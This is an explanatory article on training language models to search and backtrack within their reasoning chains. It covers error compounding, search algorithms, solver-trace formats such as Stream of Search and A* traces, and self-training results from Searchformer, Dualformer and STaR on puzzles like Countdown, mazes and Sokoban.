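# Training language models to search: exploration and backtracking in reasoning chains

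## Reasoning chains, search algorithms and training methods

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It can answer a hard question at once or first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. An ordinary chain runs straight from the question to an answer. A model trained to search writes chains in which it tries a step, detects that the step fails, goes back to an earlier point and tries something else. Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate synthetic examples of such searches. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and a checker rewards correct answers. They hope this will make the model more reliable on puzzles, mathematics and other problems where each step depends on the ones before.

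"Search" here means looking for a path to a goal within an internal representation of a problem, not looking things up on the web. The textbook chapter *Searching for Solutions*, from *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, makes the same distinction.

### Why a single chain is fragile

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that a model will write intermediate steps if its prompt contains a few worked examples. One question concerned a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model wrongly answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Having the model write a row of dots instead of the steps, or put the reasoning after the answer, did not work much better than prompting without reasoning, so the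 benefit seems to come from writing the intermediate results before the answer.

The same dependence makes the chain fragile, because the model writes from left to right and each step takes everything written so far as input, including mistakes. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how the steps after an early error usually still fit together and reinforce the error. The error is often small; Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had led Google's LaMDA 137B to a wrong answer and judged 46% of them almost correct, with only a minor flaw such as an arithmetic error or one missing step.

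Small errors add up quickly over many steps. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.95. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the model catches and repairs 80% of its errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of success rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how long a task can be before the success rate drops to a chosen level s. With step accuracy p, that length is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, this is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy and about 69 at 99%. Repairing four in five errors raises a model's step accuracy from 95% to 99%, so it can manage chains roughly five times as long.

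The 82% is a little generous, because it takes every repair to be correct and assumes that checking never discards good work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a procedure without those assumptions. The model produces a candidate step and a check accepts or rejects it. After a rejection the model tries again from the last accepted state, up to R times. If the check rejects a candidate with probability at most ρ, and at most a share α of the accepted steps is wrong, then all N steps come out right with probability at least

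[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ.

Extra retries reduce ρᴿ, the risk of running out of attempts, but they don't change α, the share of accepted steps that are wrong. If 5 of 100 candidate steps are wrong, a check that catches 80% of errors and never rejects a correct step passes 96 steps, one of them wrong. That makes α about 1.04%, and with plenty of retries a 20-step chain succeeds about 81% of the time. If the same check also rejects half of the correct steps, α rises to about 2.1% and success drops to about 66%. A model that rejects too many correct steps therefore loses accuracy as well as time.

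All of these figures assume that every step has the same chance of error and that errors at different steps are independent. Without those assumptions, a 20-step chain with an average step accuracy of 95% could succeed anywhere from 0% to 95% of the time, rather than 36%. It never succeeds if one step is always wrong and the other 19 are always right, and it succeeds 95% of the time if all the errors fall in the same 5% of problems.

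Real models depart from independence in at least two ways. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the optimal strategy for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two blocks of n pieces, and asked for one move at a time. Most moves had almost no errors, but on a few, OpenAI's o4-mini went wrong more than half the time once n reached 12. It also tended to repeat the same mistake when asked again, so majority voting over repeated samples helped little, solving 16% of runs at n = 12. Having the model play several moves ahead whenever its samples disagreed solved 56%. Correcting an error may therefore take more than retrying the same step in the same way.

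The second departure is that earlier errors make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns and inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record held, the worse the models did at turn 100, and this affected larger models too. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may have made the models less likely to simply continue the preceding text, or that leaving the earlier turns' reasoning out of the context may have helped.

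The decay is also not a fixed limit. As a counterexample, *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) presents a 196-step transcript of an MD5 hash computation, in which each result feeds the next. Under the independence formula, a model would need a step accuracy of about 99.65% to have an even chance of completing a task of that length.

### States, dead ends and search algorithms

The Game of 24 is small enough to search by hand. The player receives four numbers and must combine them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once, to make 24. A *state* is a partial solution, made up of the numbers that remain and the steps taken so far. An *action* leads from one state to the next. For example, if the player starts with 4, 9, 10 and 13, computing 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10. The *search tree* contains every state reachable from the starting numbers, with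 one branch for each action. Four numbers form six pairs, and four operations on each pair give 24 possible first actions. Each of these can be followed by 12 second actions, and each of those by 4 third actions. This gives 1,152 complete sequences, even when each subtraction and division is counted in only one order.

A *dead end* is a state from which no continuation reaches the goal. If the player starts with 4 + 9 = 13, the numbers left are 10, 13 and 13, and no combination of them makes 24. Dead ends are harder to notice than mistakes because the step is correct, and the solver has to look further down the branch to find the problem. A *heuristic*, which is a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, helps here. For example, 1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach 24.

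Search algorithms differ mainly in which state they examine next.

**Depth-first search** follows one branch to its end, then backtracks to the most recent state with an untried action. For example, it might start from 4, 4 and 10, compute 4 + 4 = 8, and find that 8 and 10 cannot make 24. It would then go back to 4, 4 and 10, compute 10 − 4 = 6, and reach 24 with 4 × 6. The method needs little memory but can spend a long time exploring states that follow from a bad first move.

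**Breadth-first search** examines every state one action from the start, then every state two actions away, and so on. It finds a solution with the fewest actions, but the number of states multiplies at each level. A common way to limit this growth is to keep only the few most promising states per level.

**Best-first search** always continues from the most promising state found so far, wherever it lies in the tree. Its best-known form, A* (pronounced "A star"), ranks states by the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost, called the heuristic. The same textbook's section *Informed (Heuristic) Search* gives a route-finding example in which a place, E, seems close to the goal but has no road onward. A* explores E early, drops it, and returns to an alternative that had looked worse. If the heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost and the problem meets some mild conditions,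 the first solution A* returns has the lowest possible cost.

**Monte Carlo tree search** is useful where good heuristics are hard to write. It repeatedly moves down the tree, adds a new state, continues from there to an outcome, and records that outcome for every state on the path. Over many repetitions, the search visits branches with good outcomes more often, while its selection formula ensures that it still visits some branches it has rarely tried.

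### External and internal search

To apply these algorithms to a language model, one can treat the problem and the steps written so far as the state, and a possible next step as an action. In *external search*, an ordinary program runs the algorithm: it stores the tree, chooses which state to explore next, and calls the model only to propose or score steps.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is the standard early example of tree search with a language model. For the Game of 24, its program prompted GPT-4 to propose next equations from the current numbers. It then had the model rate each resulting state three times as sure, likely or impossible to reach 24, kept the five best states, and repeated the process until there were no numbers left to combine. On 100 relatively hard games in May 2023, GPT-4 solved 4% with chain-of-thought prompting and 74% with the tree search. About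 60% of the chains had already failed after the first equation, because the remaining numbers could no longer make 24.

The gap between 4% and 74% overstates what the tree itself contributes, since the search used far more computation than a single chain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the search used about 280 model calls per game, four for each of about 70 states. A fairer comparison is with 100 independent chains, credited if any one of them is correct, which reached 49%. The tree search still did better, even though it had no access to the correct answer when choosing among states. Its advantage was smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that GPT-4 already handled well, where Yao and colleagues measured 86% for chain-of-thought prompting and 90% for their method.

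Their crossword experiment tests the effect of backtracking more directly. With depth-first search, GPT-4 filled in 60% of the words correctly. Without backtracking, the program kept filling in the most promising clue, overwriting earlier words if necessary, and the figure fell to 20%. The test used only 20 puzzles, but the difference is large.

In *internal search*, the model itself writes the proposals, judgements and returns to earlier steps in one chain of thought, without an outside program. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, call this an "intrinsic" policy. They contrast it with "extrinsic" methods, which fix the search strategy in advance, take a lot of computation to run and don't improve the model's own reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) notes that developers can also record external searches and use them as training data, so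 that a model learns to search without the control program.

An external program stores the search tree exactly and can return to any state. A model searching internally has to restate the earlier state correctly from its own text, and the failed branches stay in view while it continues. Sinha and colleagues' findings on planted errors suggest that these branches could do harm, though a branch that the model has recognised and marked as a failure differs from an unnoticed mistake. Neither form of search can make up for missing knowledge. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) observes that if the model never proposes the step that a solution needs, more searching will not produce it.

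### How training changes the chain

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) takes a model already trained on general text and trains it further to reproduce chosen examples. The model predicts each token in an example from the tokens before it, and training adjusts the model to make the actual token more probable. A *gold path*, a correct solution with no failed attempts, gives the model no examples of recovering from a failed attempt. A *search trace* records the whole search, including failed branches and returns to earlier steps, so it contains many such examples. People seldom record their reasoning this way, so developers often take traces from a *solver*, a conventional program that solves the puzzle, for example by depth-first search, and logs its steps.

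During SFT the model always continues from the example's text, but in use it continues from its own text, including any errors. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) notes that SFT does not explicitly control how these errors accumulate, and bounds the final error by a product over the steps. On a task that imitates the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm, both the bound and the measured error could grow exponentially with the number of steps.

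In *self-training*, the developer samples many solutions from the model, keeps the good ones (usually those with a correct final answer), fine-tunes the model on them, and repeats. Because the filter checks only the answer, it keeps some solutions that happen to reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Wei and colleagues inspected 50 chains with correct answers and found that two were correct only by coincidence.

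*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) also works from the model's own attempts, but it usually learns from the failures too. The model attempts a problem, and a checker compares the answer with a known solution or runs a test. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely and, in most versions, those in failed attempts less likely. One widely used algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. If chains that backtrack reach correct answers more often, training will favour backtracking, even when the reward doesn't measure search directly. But RLVR can only strengthen what the model already does some of the time, which is a reason to start with SFT on search traces when a model hardly ever backtracks on its own.

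## Writing a solver's search as training text

A developer who takes search traces from a solver has to choose a linearization, which is a way to write a branching search as a single text, including how much of the solver's working to show. Early experiments chose quite different linearizations.

### Imitating the procedure as well as the answer

The idea came from robotics and game playing. A common way to train an agent is behavioural cloning: record what an expert does in each situation, then train a network to go straight from situation to action. When the expert is a planning algorithm, this throws away everything the algorithm computed on the way. Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, kept those computations. Their network first predicts the expert's intermediate results x₀, x₁, …, x_L and only then the action a. Where each result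 depends only on the previous one, the probability the network learns for a situation s is

p(a, x₀, …, x_L | s) = p(a | x_L) · p(x_L | x_{L−1}) · … · p(x₁ | x₀) · p(x₀ | s).

In the maze experiment, the expert was breadth-first search. Each intermediate result was a grid the size of the maze, showing which cells the search had reached and by which move. The network produced these grids in sequence until the search reached the goal, and the path back to the start gave the first move. This agent always reached the goal on mazes it had never seen. Behavioural cloning solved 0% of the larger mazes but close to 100% of the mazes it had trained on, so the network was big enough but had failed to generalise.

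Another variant predicted the grids as a side task, without computing the action from them. This helped in small mazes but not in large ones. Wei and colleagues similarly found that language models benefited little from reasoning placed after the answer. In both cases, the intermediate work seems to help when the answer is computed from it.

Yang and colleagues trained an agent to imitate Monte Carlo tree search in a set of small video games. The full record of the search was too unwieldy to imitate, so they kept only the best line of play from the final tree, written backwards from its end. This left out the rejected branches, but the agent still scored higher than the behavioural-cloning agents in every game. They named two drawbacks, which also apply to language models: the method needs extra computation at each decision, and finding a good encoding takes trial and error.

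### Countdown

Much of the work on search traces uses a puzzle called Countdown, named after the British television game. *(The Final) Countdown* (Alliot, 2015) describes the show's numbers round, in which contestants get six numbers from a pool of 24 (1 to 10 twice, plus 25, 50, 75 and 100) and combine them with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. Research versions are usually smaller. Gandhi and colleagues used four numbers and targets from 10 to 100. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) also uses four numbers, and states that each must be used exactly once. The Game of 24 is the special case in which the target is always 24.

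With four numbers, the search tree therefore has the same size as in the Game of 24, 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 paths. A fifth number adds a level with 40 moves at the top, bringing the total to 46,080, and a sixth brings it to 2,764,800. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChainSearch* that the puzzle is NP-complete for arbitrarily many numbers. Answers to such problems are quick to check, but no known method always finds them quickly.

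Countdown suits this research because a few lines of code can generate unlimited problems and check any answer. The arithmetic is also simple enough for a small model, although choosing the moves is hard.

### One search, written out

Given the target 10 and the numbers 2, 3 and 5, a person sees at once that 2 + 3 + 5 = 10, but a depth-first solver has to find this by trying moves. The table shortens the wording of a trace that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated for this problem in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, and shows the gold path alongside it.

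| Search trace | Gold path |
|---|---|
| Numbers 2, 3, 5; target 10 | Numbers 2, 3, 5; target 10 |
| Try 2 × 5 = 10, leaving 3, 10 | |
| Try 3 + 10 = 13: not the target | |
| Return to 3, 10 | |
| Try 10 − 3 = 7: not the target | |
| Return to 2, 3, 5 | |
| Try 2 × 3 = 6, leaving 5, 6 | |
| Try 5 + 6 = 11: not the target | |
| Return to 5, 6 | |
| Try 6 − 5 = 1: not the target | |
| Return to 2, 3, 5 | |
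| Try 2 + 3 = 5, leaving 5, 5 | 2 + 3 = 5, leaving 5, 5 |
| Try 5 + 5 = 10: goal reached | 5 + 5 = 10: goal reached |

The first branch looks finished when 2 × 5 gives 10, but the 3 is still unused. Both ways of using the 3 miss the target, so the solver returns to the original numbers. The second branch fails in the same way, and the third succeeds. Altogether, the solver completes five of the 48 possible paths.

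The left-hand column contains several examples of backtracking that a model can learn from. It also contains the wrong moves, and next-token training makes both more probable.

For larger problems, the columns differ much more. One sample problem in the Stream of Search paper is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. The gold path takes three operations. The breadth-first trace contains 31 operations before reaching a different solution: 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18.

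### What the text states and what it leaves out

The trace above is in the Stream of Search format. Gandhi and colleagues first listed the parts that search algorithms share, then decided which ones the trace should show.

| Part of the search | In the trace? |
|---|---|
| Current state and goal | Written out |
| Exploration choice (which state comes next) | Written out |
| Backtracking | Written out |
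| Goal check | Written out |
| Heuristic and the values it gives to states | Left implicit |
| Pruning (discarding unpromising branches) | Left implicit |

The text omits some of the solver's reasons. From 3 and 10, for example, the solver could also have computed 3 × 10 = 30, but a pruning rule excluded that move from the search. The rule uses a heuristic that measures how far the sum of the remaining numbers is from the target, and 30 is 20 away from the target of 10, which exceeds this search's limit of 10. The trace doesn't include this explanation, so a model can learn from it only that the search skipped the move.

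Gandhi and colleagues deliberately left the values that the solver's heuristic assigns to states out of the trace. The model learns to reproduce whatever steps the trace spells out. If a part stays implicit, they argue, the model is more likely to form its own internal version, which later training can improve. A trace that printed the heuristic's values would teach the model to calculate that particular heuristic. Without them, the model has to work out for itself which states look promising, and its judgement may end up better than the solver's. Leaving the values out also lets one format serve many solvers, since solvers with different heuristics produce the same kinds of lines in a different order.

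The disadvantage is that the model often can't predict the next line from the text. Several moves may be equally reasonable, and the solver's choice depends on a number that isn't in the text. At those points the model can only learn how often solvers make each choice.

### Learning from twelve imperfect solvers

The Stream of Search dataset came from 12 solver strategies, two depth-first and ten breadth-first. The breadth-first strategies kept between one and five states at each expansion. Half of the strategies used the sum heuristic described above, and the other half measured the distance to the nearest factor of the target. Together they produced 500,000 traces, about 57% of which reached the target. Every problem had a solution, so the other 43% failed because the solver had pruned the branch that led to it. An exhaustive search would have solved every problem, but its traces would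 have been much longer.

Gandhi and colleagues trained a model with 250 million parameters from scratch on these traces, failures included. They trained an identical model on gold paths for the same 500,000 problems, using the same number of training steps. The gold-path model saw 500,000 correct solutions, while the search model saw about 285,000. On new sets of numbers, the search model solved 51.27% of problems and the gold-path model solved 25.73%. The search model still solved 49.0% of problems when the targets had never occurred in training.

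The search model also had more to do than the solvers it imitated. A solver uses ordinary code to carry out each move, so its arithmetic is reliable, but the model had to do the arithmetic and update the list of remaining numbers itself. It averaged a little over two arithmetic errors per trace, but very rarely jumped to a state that the search had never created. An error on an abandoned branch need not affect the score, because a trace only had to contain a valid solution somewhere.

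The model did not closely copy any one solver. The states it visited overlapped most with those visited by depth-first search using the sum heuristic, with a score of 0.57, where 1 means the same states. The scores are averages over many problems, so the model could be blending strategies or switching between them from problem to problem.

The search model doubled accuracy, but it wrote far more text and so used much more computation per problem. A typical successful trace visits about 75 states, while a gold path has three steps. The model's 51% accuracy is also a little below the solvers' own average, as one would expect from a model trained to imitate them. Qin and colleagues later found that training on fixed traces can lock a model into a poor search strategy.

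### A* traces with the costs printed

At about the same time, *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) instead included the heuristic values in its training traces. Each trace records an A\* search with two kinds of entry. A *create* token marks a state that the search has discovered and added to its waiting list, and a *close* token marks one that it has taken off the list to expand. Each entry gives the state, its cost so far and its estimated remaining cost (the heuristic).

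One example is a three-by-three maze with the start at (0, 2) and the goal at (1, 0). The solver estimates the remaining distance to the goal as the number of steps it would take if there were no walls.

| Entry | Cell | Cost so far | Estimated remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| create | (0, 2) | 0 | 3 |
| close | (0, 2) | 0 | 3 |
| create | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| close | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| create | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
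| create | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| close | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| create | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| close | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 |

The finished plan, a list of cells, comes after the trace. After the sixth entry, two cells are waiting, both with a total of 3. The solver happens to choose (0, 0) and leaves the other unused. This format has no token for backtracking. When A* switches branches, the trace shows it closing a cell it created some time earlier.

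Because the text includes both costs, a model can in principle identify the next cell to close as the waiting cell with the lowest total cost, unless several cells tie. Lehnert and colleagues produced one dataset in which A* broke ties by a fixed rule and another in which it broke them at random, so that a model trained on the second would learn to produce varied searches.

They then compared *search-augmented* models, which write the trace and then the plan, with *solution-only* models, which write just the plan, training all of them from scratch. On mazes, the search-augmented models did much better when training data was scarce. Even the smallest, with 15 million parameters, beat a solution-only model with 175 million. The solution-only models' accuracy dropped sharply with 100,000 training examples or fewer, and it also fell quickly as the mazes grew.

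On the fixed-rule data, search-augmented models reproduced the A* trace without a single wrong token for more than 90% of the test mazes, though the traces ran to thousands of tokens. This is surprising given how errors build up over long chains. Under the independence formula, a model needs about 99.97% accuracy per token to have an even chance of writing 2,000 correct tokens. Models can evidently reach that accuracy on a mechanical procedure whose inputs are all in the text, at least if they do nothing else.

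The second test was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked docks. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The models tried each of 200 unseen puzzles 64 times. A puzzle counted as solved if any attempt gave a working plan, and as optimally solved if any attempt gave a shortest possible plan.

| Parameters | Model | Solved | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
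| 45 million | Solution-only | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| 45 million | Search-augmented | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| 175 million | Solution-only | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| 175 million | Search-augmented | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| 747 million | Solution-only | 96.5% | 92.2% |

At 175 million parameters, writing out the search did not help the model solve more puzzles, as the half-point difference is smaller than the standard error. It did improve plan quality, with 93.2% against 90.0% for shortest plans. This is plausible because a model can often find a workable plan by recognising a familiar position, but has to compare alternatives to find the shortest one. The solution-only model with 747 million parameters nearly closed this gap. Allowing 64 attempts raises every figure in the table, so none of them measures how reliable a single attempt is.

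These 2024 figures are out of date as measures of what language models can do. They come from small networks, each trained on one kind of puzzle that an ordinary program solves easily. They are still useful as a comparison, because the problems stayed the same and the main difference was whether the training text included the search.

### Keeping the state within reach

A trace can contain all the information a model needs and still be hard to learn from. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a simple task, visiting every node of a tree in depth-first order. Before going back to a parent node, the model has to check that it has visited all k of its children. In a plain depth-first log, the records of those visits are scattered through the text. If the model retrieves each record correctly with probability r, it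 gets the whole check right with probability about rᵏ. At r = 0.99 and 64 children, that is 53%. Measured accuracy fell roughly in line with this formula.

Rewriting the log so that each step lists the children already visited made depth-first order as easy to learn as breadth-first order, whose log already lists the queue of waiting nodes at each step.

After each return to an earlier state, the Stream of Search format restates the remaining numbers and the operations that led to them, but not the moves the search has already tried from there. In the worked example, when the solver comes back to 2, 3, 5 for the second time, the model has to use earlier text to determine that 2 × 5 and 2 × 3 have failed.

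Phua and colleagues identified a second problem, which restating the state does not fix. The decision to continue or backtrack should depend only on the current state, but in a model trained on whole traces, the route taken to that state can also influence the decision. They gave models pairs of inputs with identical states but different histories, and an ordinary transformer sometimes made different decisions for the two inputs. Blocking its access to earlier decisions necessarily removed the inconsistency. The fix relied on an outside program that wrote out the full state at each step, including the alternatives already tried. A model that searches entirely in its own text would lose that record if it could no longer see its earlier steps.

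The position of a passage in the text can matter too. The same few lines of search may come early or late in a trace, depending on how many failures precede them. Some models encode each token's absolute position, while others use rotary encoding, which compares only the distances between tokens. Zhang and colleagues trained 54 models on Stream of Search traces and found that rotary encoding did better in 25 of 27 matched pairs. The average advantage was about 3 points among the largest models, but one pair scored 54% and 42%. Each configuration was trained only once, and many test problems also occurred in the training data, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

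### Learning the moves before the search

Nwadike and colleagues used a similar format in October 2026 for the six-number game with targets from 100 to 999. Their solver is a modified A* search guided by rules of thumb from human players. In the traces, a BACK token marks each return to an earlier state. When they trained a model directly on these traces, it made arithmetic errors, lost track of the remaining numbers and repeated itself, even though the training loss looked stable.

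They therefore added an earlier training stage with almost seven million random traces, which contained valid moves and returns but did not have to reach the target. After this stage, 94% of the model's operations were legal, but it solved only 25% of problems. Fine-tuning on the A* traces raised the share solved to 71%, in a model with 3 million parameters. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 51% for Stream of Search, because this version of the game lets players leave numbers unused. The staged results suggest that carrying out moves correctly and choosing good ones are partly separate skills, and that a model can learn the first from text that isn't directed at a goal.

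Their traces also show that the solver sometimes backtracks from a state that isn't a dead end. In one, the target is 202 and the solver starts with 8 × 25 = 200. It goes back, tries two other products, then computes 8 × 25 again and adds 2. The first state was one step from the solution when the solver left it. This is normal for A*, but a model that imitates such a trace practices abandoning good states as well as bad ones.

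### The length of a trace

Length is the main practical limit on all of these formats. Gandhi and colleagues stayed with four numbers because traces for five could reach 60,000 tokens, and their model could handle only 4,096. Some of the Sokoban traces reached almost 100,000 tokens. Lehnert and colleagues dropped every trace above 10,000 tokens to fit their hardware's memory, and note that trace length may grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Because each token attends to all the earlier ones, the computation for attention grows with the square of the trace's length, so a trace 15 times as long needs about 225 times as much.

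A cutoff also changes what the model learns, because the hardest problems tend to have the longest traces. The Sokoban results therefore cover only puzzles that A* could solve within 10,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues allowed their models 512 tokens per answer. The two models whose results they split by problem size solved about 80% of problems with three numbers but only 10–20% of those with four. Problems with four numbers are harder anyway, but the token limit was also tight, since the solver's own traces reached the target within 512 tokens on fewer than half of the test problems.

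One way to shorten a search trace is to leave out steps. Qin and colleagues guessed that a model could look one move ahead without writing the move out, so they removed the last step of each branch from their depth-first Countdown traces. A model trained on the shortened traces did better than one trained on the full ones. Another way is to find searches that need fewer steps, and both 2024 teams later fine-tuned their models on the better searches those models had produced.

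## Training a model on its own better searches

A model that imitates a solver also imitates the solver's wasted steps. But the model's searches for the same problem vary in length, and some succeed where others fail. In each round of self-training, the developer samples several searches per problem, keeps those that meet a standard, such as reaching a correct answer or doing so in fewer tokens, and fine-tunes the model on them.

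For a problem x and a sampled search y, fine-tuning maximises the average of

1[M(y, x) > τ] · log p(y | x),

where M scores the search and τ is the pass mark. The bracket equals 1 if the search passes and 0 if it fails, so failed searches drop out of the sum. The model learns to copy good searches, but nothing in the formula directly teaches it to avoid bad ones.

### Why the samples must vary

If 5% of a model's searches for a puzzle are correct and shorter than the solver's, a batch of 32 contains at least one such search about 81% of the time. Extra samples add nothing if the model writes the same search every time.

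Lehnert and colleagues got the necessary variety by training on their randomized A* traces. The program broke ties at random and shuffled the order in which it expanded the states that follow the current one. Every run still follows A*'s rules, and the method is no less efficient, but some runs reach the goal sooner by luck.

### Searchformer

Lehnert and colleagues started with their 45-million-parameter model, which had learned to imitate randomized A* on Sokoban. The model generated 32 searches for each training puzzle. If the shortest search with an optimal plan was also shorter than the puzzle's A* trace, they replaced the trace with that search. Otherwise they kept the A* trace, so the hard puzzles stayed in the training set. They fine-tuned the model on the revised set for 10,000 steps, called the result Searchformer, and repeated the procedure twice.

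The table shows results on the same 200 test puzzles as before. The last column is the length of A*'s trace divided by the length of the model's shortest trace, averaged over optimally solved puzzles. Values above 1 mean the model's search was shorter.

| Model | Solved | Solved optimally | A* length ÷ model length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 92.5% | 90.8% | 0.92 |
| Round 1 | 95.5% | 93.5% | 1.06 |
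| Round 2 | 96.0% | 93.4% | 1.18 |
| Round 3 | 95.5% | 93.7% | 1.34 |

Nearly all the improvement in plans came in the first round, but the searches kept getting shorter in later rounds. After three rounds, the model's average trace was 26.8% shorter than A*'s on the puzzles it solved optimally. The evidence for better plans is weaker than the evidence for shorter searches, because plans improved only from 90.8% to 93.7%, and each figure has a standard error of 1.6 points.

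*Dualformer* (Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) compared the same kinds of model on 1,000 puzzles and found a smaller gain, from 92.9% solved optimally to 94.5% after three rounds. The average trace shrank by only 9%, from 3,600 tokens to 3,283, though this average includes failed attempts. The model also found fewer different correct plans, averaging 2.9 per 64 attempts at a puzzle before self-training and 2.5 after it. Any such loop runs this risk, since each round depends on variety that the previous round may have reduced. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, because each round requires 3.2 million searches for 100,000 training puzzles.

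### Dualformer: leaving out parts of the trace

Su and colleagues' own method shortens traces without any sampling. They took the same kind of A* traces, with their create and close entries, and removed parts of them at random during training. There are four levels of removal:

- all the close entries
- the close entries and all the costs
- the close entries, the costs and a random 30% of the create entries
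- the whole trace, leaving only the plan

The program draws a level each time an example comes up, so the model may see the same maze once with its full trace and later with none. For mazes, 45% of draws kept the full trace and 5% left only the plan. The first token of the answer controls whether the finished model, Dualformer, writes out a search. If the user supplies "create", the model writes a search and then a plan, and if the user supplies "plan", it writes only the plan. If the user supplies neither, the model generates the first token itself, and it wrote out a search more often for larger mazes and those with more walls.

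The next table gives results for 30 × 30 mazes, again with 64 attempts at each. All the models have 15 million parameters.

| Model | Average trace length (tokens) | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on plans only | none | 30.0% |
| Dualformer, plan only | none | 80.0% |
| Trained on full traces | 1,538 | 93.3% |
| Dualformer, with search | 854 | 97.6% |
| Dualformer, choosing for itself | 617 | 96.6% |

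The jump from 30% to 80% is the most surprising result, since neither model writes any search before its plan. Learning to write searches evidently improved the plans Dualformer produces without them. Training on a mix of only full traces and bare plans worked less well at every proportion Su and colleagues tried, so the partly shortened traces matter too.

A Dualformer trace can be shorter even when the model searches the same states, because leaving out costs and close entries reduces the text per state. Searchformer's traces keep the full format, so they can only get shorter by containing fewer entries.

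On Sokoban, Dualformer's written searches averaged 1,482 tokens, less than half the length of Searchformer's after three rounds, and both models solved 94.5% of puzzles optimally. Searchformer was more consistent, finding an optimal plan in at least three of its 64 attempts on 91.4% of puzzles, compared with 87.6% for Dualformer. Dualformer found more distinct plans, with 4.7 per puzzle compared with Searchformer's 2.5.

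Dualformer's performance depended heavily on the kind of maze it had trained on. Su and colleagues trained one model on 20 × 20 mazes in which walls filled 30–50% of the cells. It found shortest paths in nearly all new mazes of that kind, but in none of the 50 test mazes with 10% walls or the 50 with 20%. More open mazes should not be harder to search. Su and colleagues suspect that the problem descriptions, which list the walls, were too short for the model to handle.

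Dropping random steps from the worked solutions used to train language models on competition mathematics also raised their single-attempt accuracy, from 16.9% to 18.6% for Mistral-7B and from 19.7% to 20.5% for Llama-3-8B. The solutions contain no failed branches, so the experiment shows that models can do without some written steps but doesn't test search.

### Stream of Search after STaR and APA

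In Countdown the main problem is finding any solution, so Gandhi and colleagues selected for correctness. They used STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a standard form of the self-training loop. In each round, the model wrote searches for training problems until it had 100,000 correct searches. They then fine-tuned the original Stream of Search model, rather than the previous round's model, on these searches. They stopped after three rounds, when accuracy levelled off.

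They also tried a reinforcement learning method, advantage-induced policy alignment (APA), which rewards searches for being correct and short. APA is an *actor-critic* method: alongside the model that writes the search (the actor), a second network (the critic) learns to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished search. The *advantage* A of a token measures how much better the search turned out than the critic had predicted. For each token a that follows a text s, training minimises

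(log p(a | s) − log p_ref(a | s) − A/λ)²,

where p_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the model. The expression reaches its minimum when the new log-probability exceeds the old one by A/λ. Tokens that lead to better results than expected therefore become more likely, and disappointing ones become less likely. A larger λ keeps the model closer to the frozen copy. When accuracy stopped rising, Gandhi and colleagues replaced the frozen copy with the current model and continued, three times in all.

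| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy, new targets | States visited per correct search | Arithmetic errors per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream of Search | 51.3% | 49.0% | 75 | 2.2 |
| After STaR | 55.6% | 53.3% | 66 | 1.9 |
| After APA | 56.5% | 54.2% | 65 | 0.7 |

Gandhi and colleagues describe the gains as about 5 and 6 points, slightly more than the table shows. STaR's searches became shorter even though it selected only for correctness, probably because long searches are more likely to run out of space before reaching the target. Part of the improvement with APA may be better arithmetic, since errors fell by about 70%.

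The gains are also modest, since changing the model architecture raised accuracy about as much as three rounds of STaR. *Guided Stream of Search* (Moon, Park and Song, 2024) repeated the initial training with the GPT-2 architecture instead of GPT-Neo at the same size, and accuracy rose from 53.5% to 57.5%.

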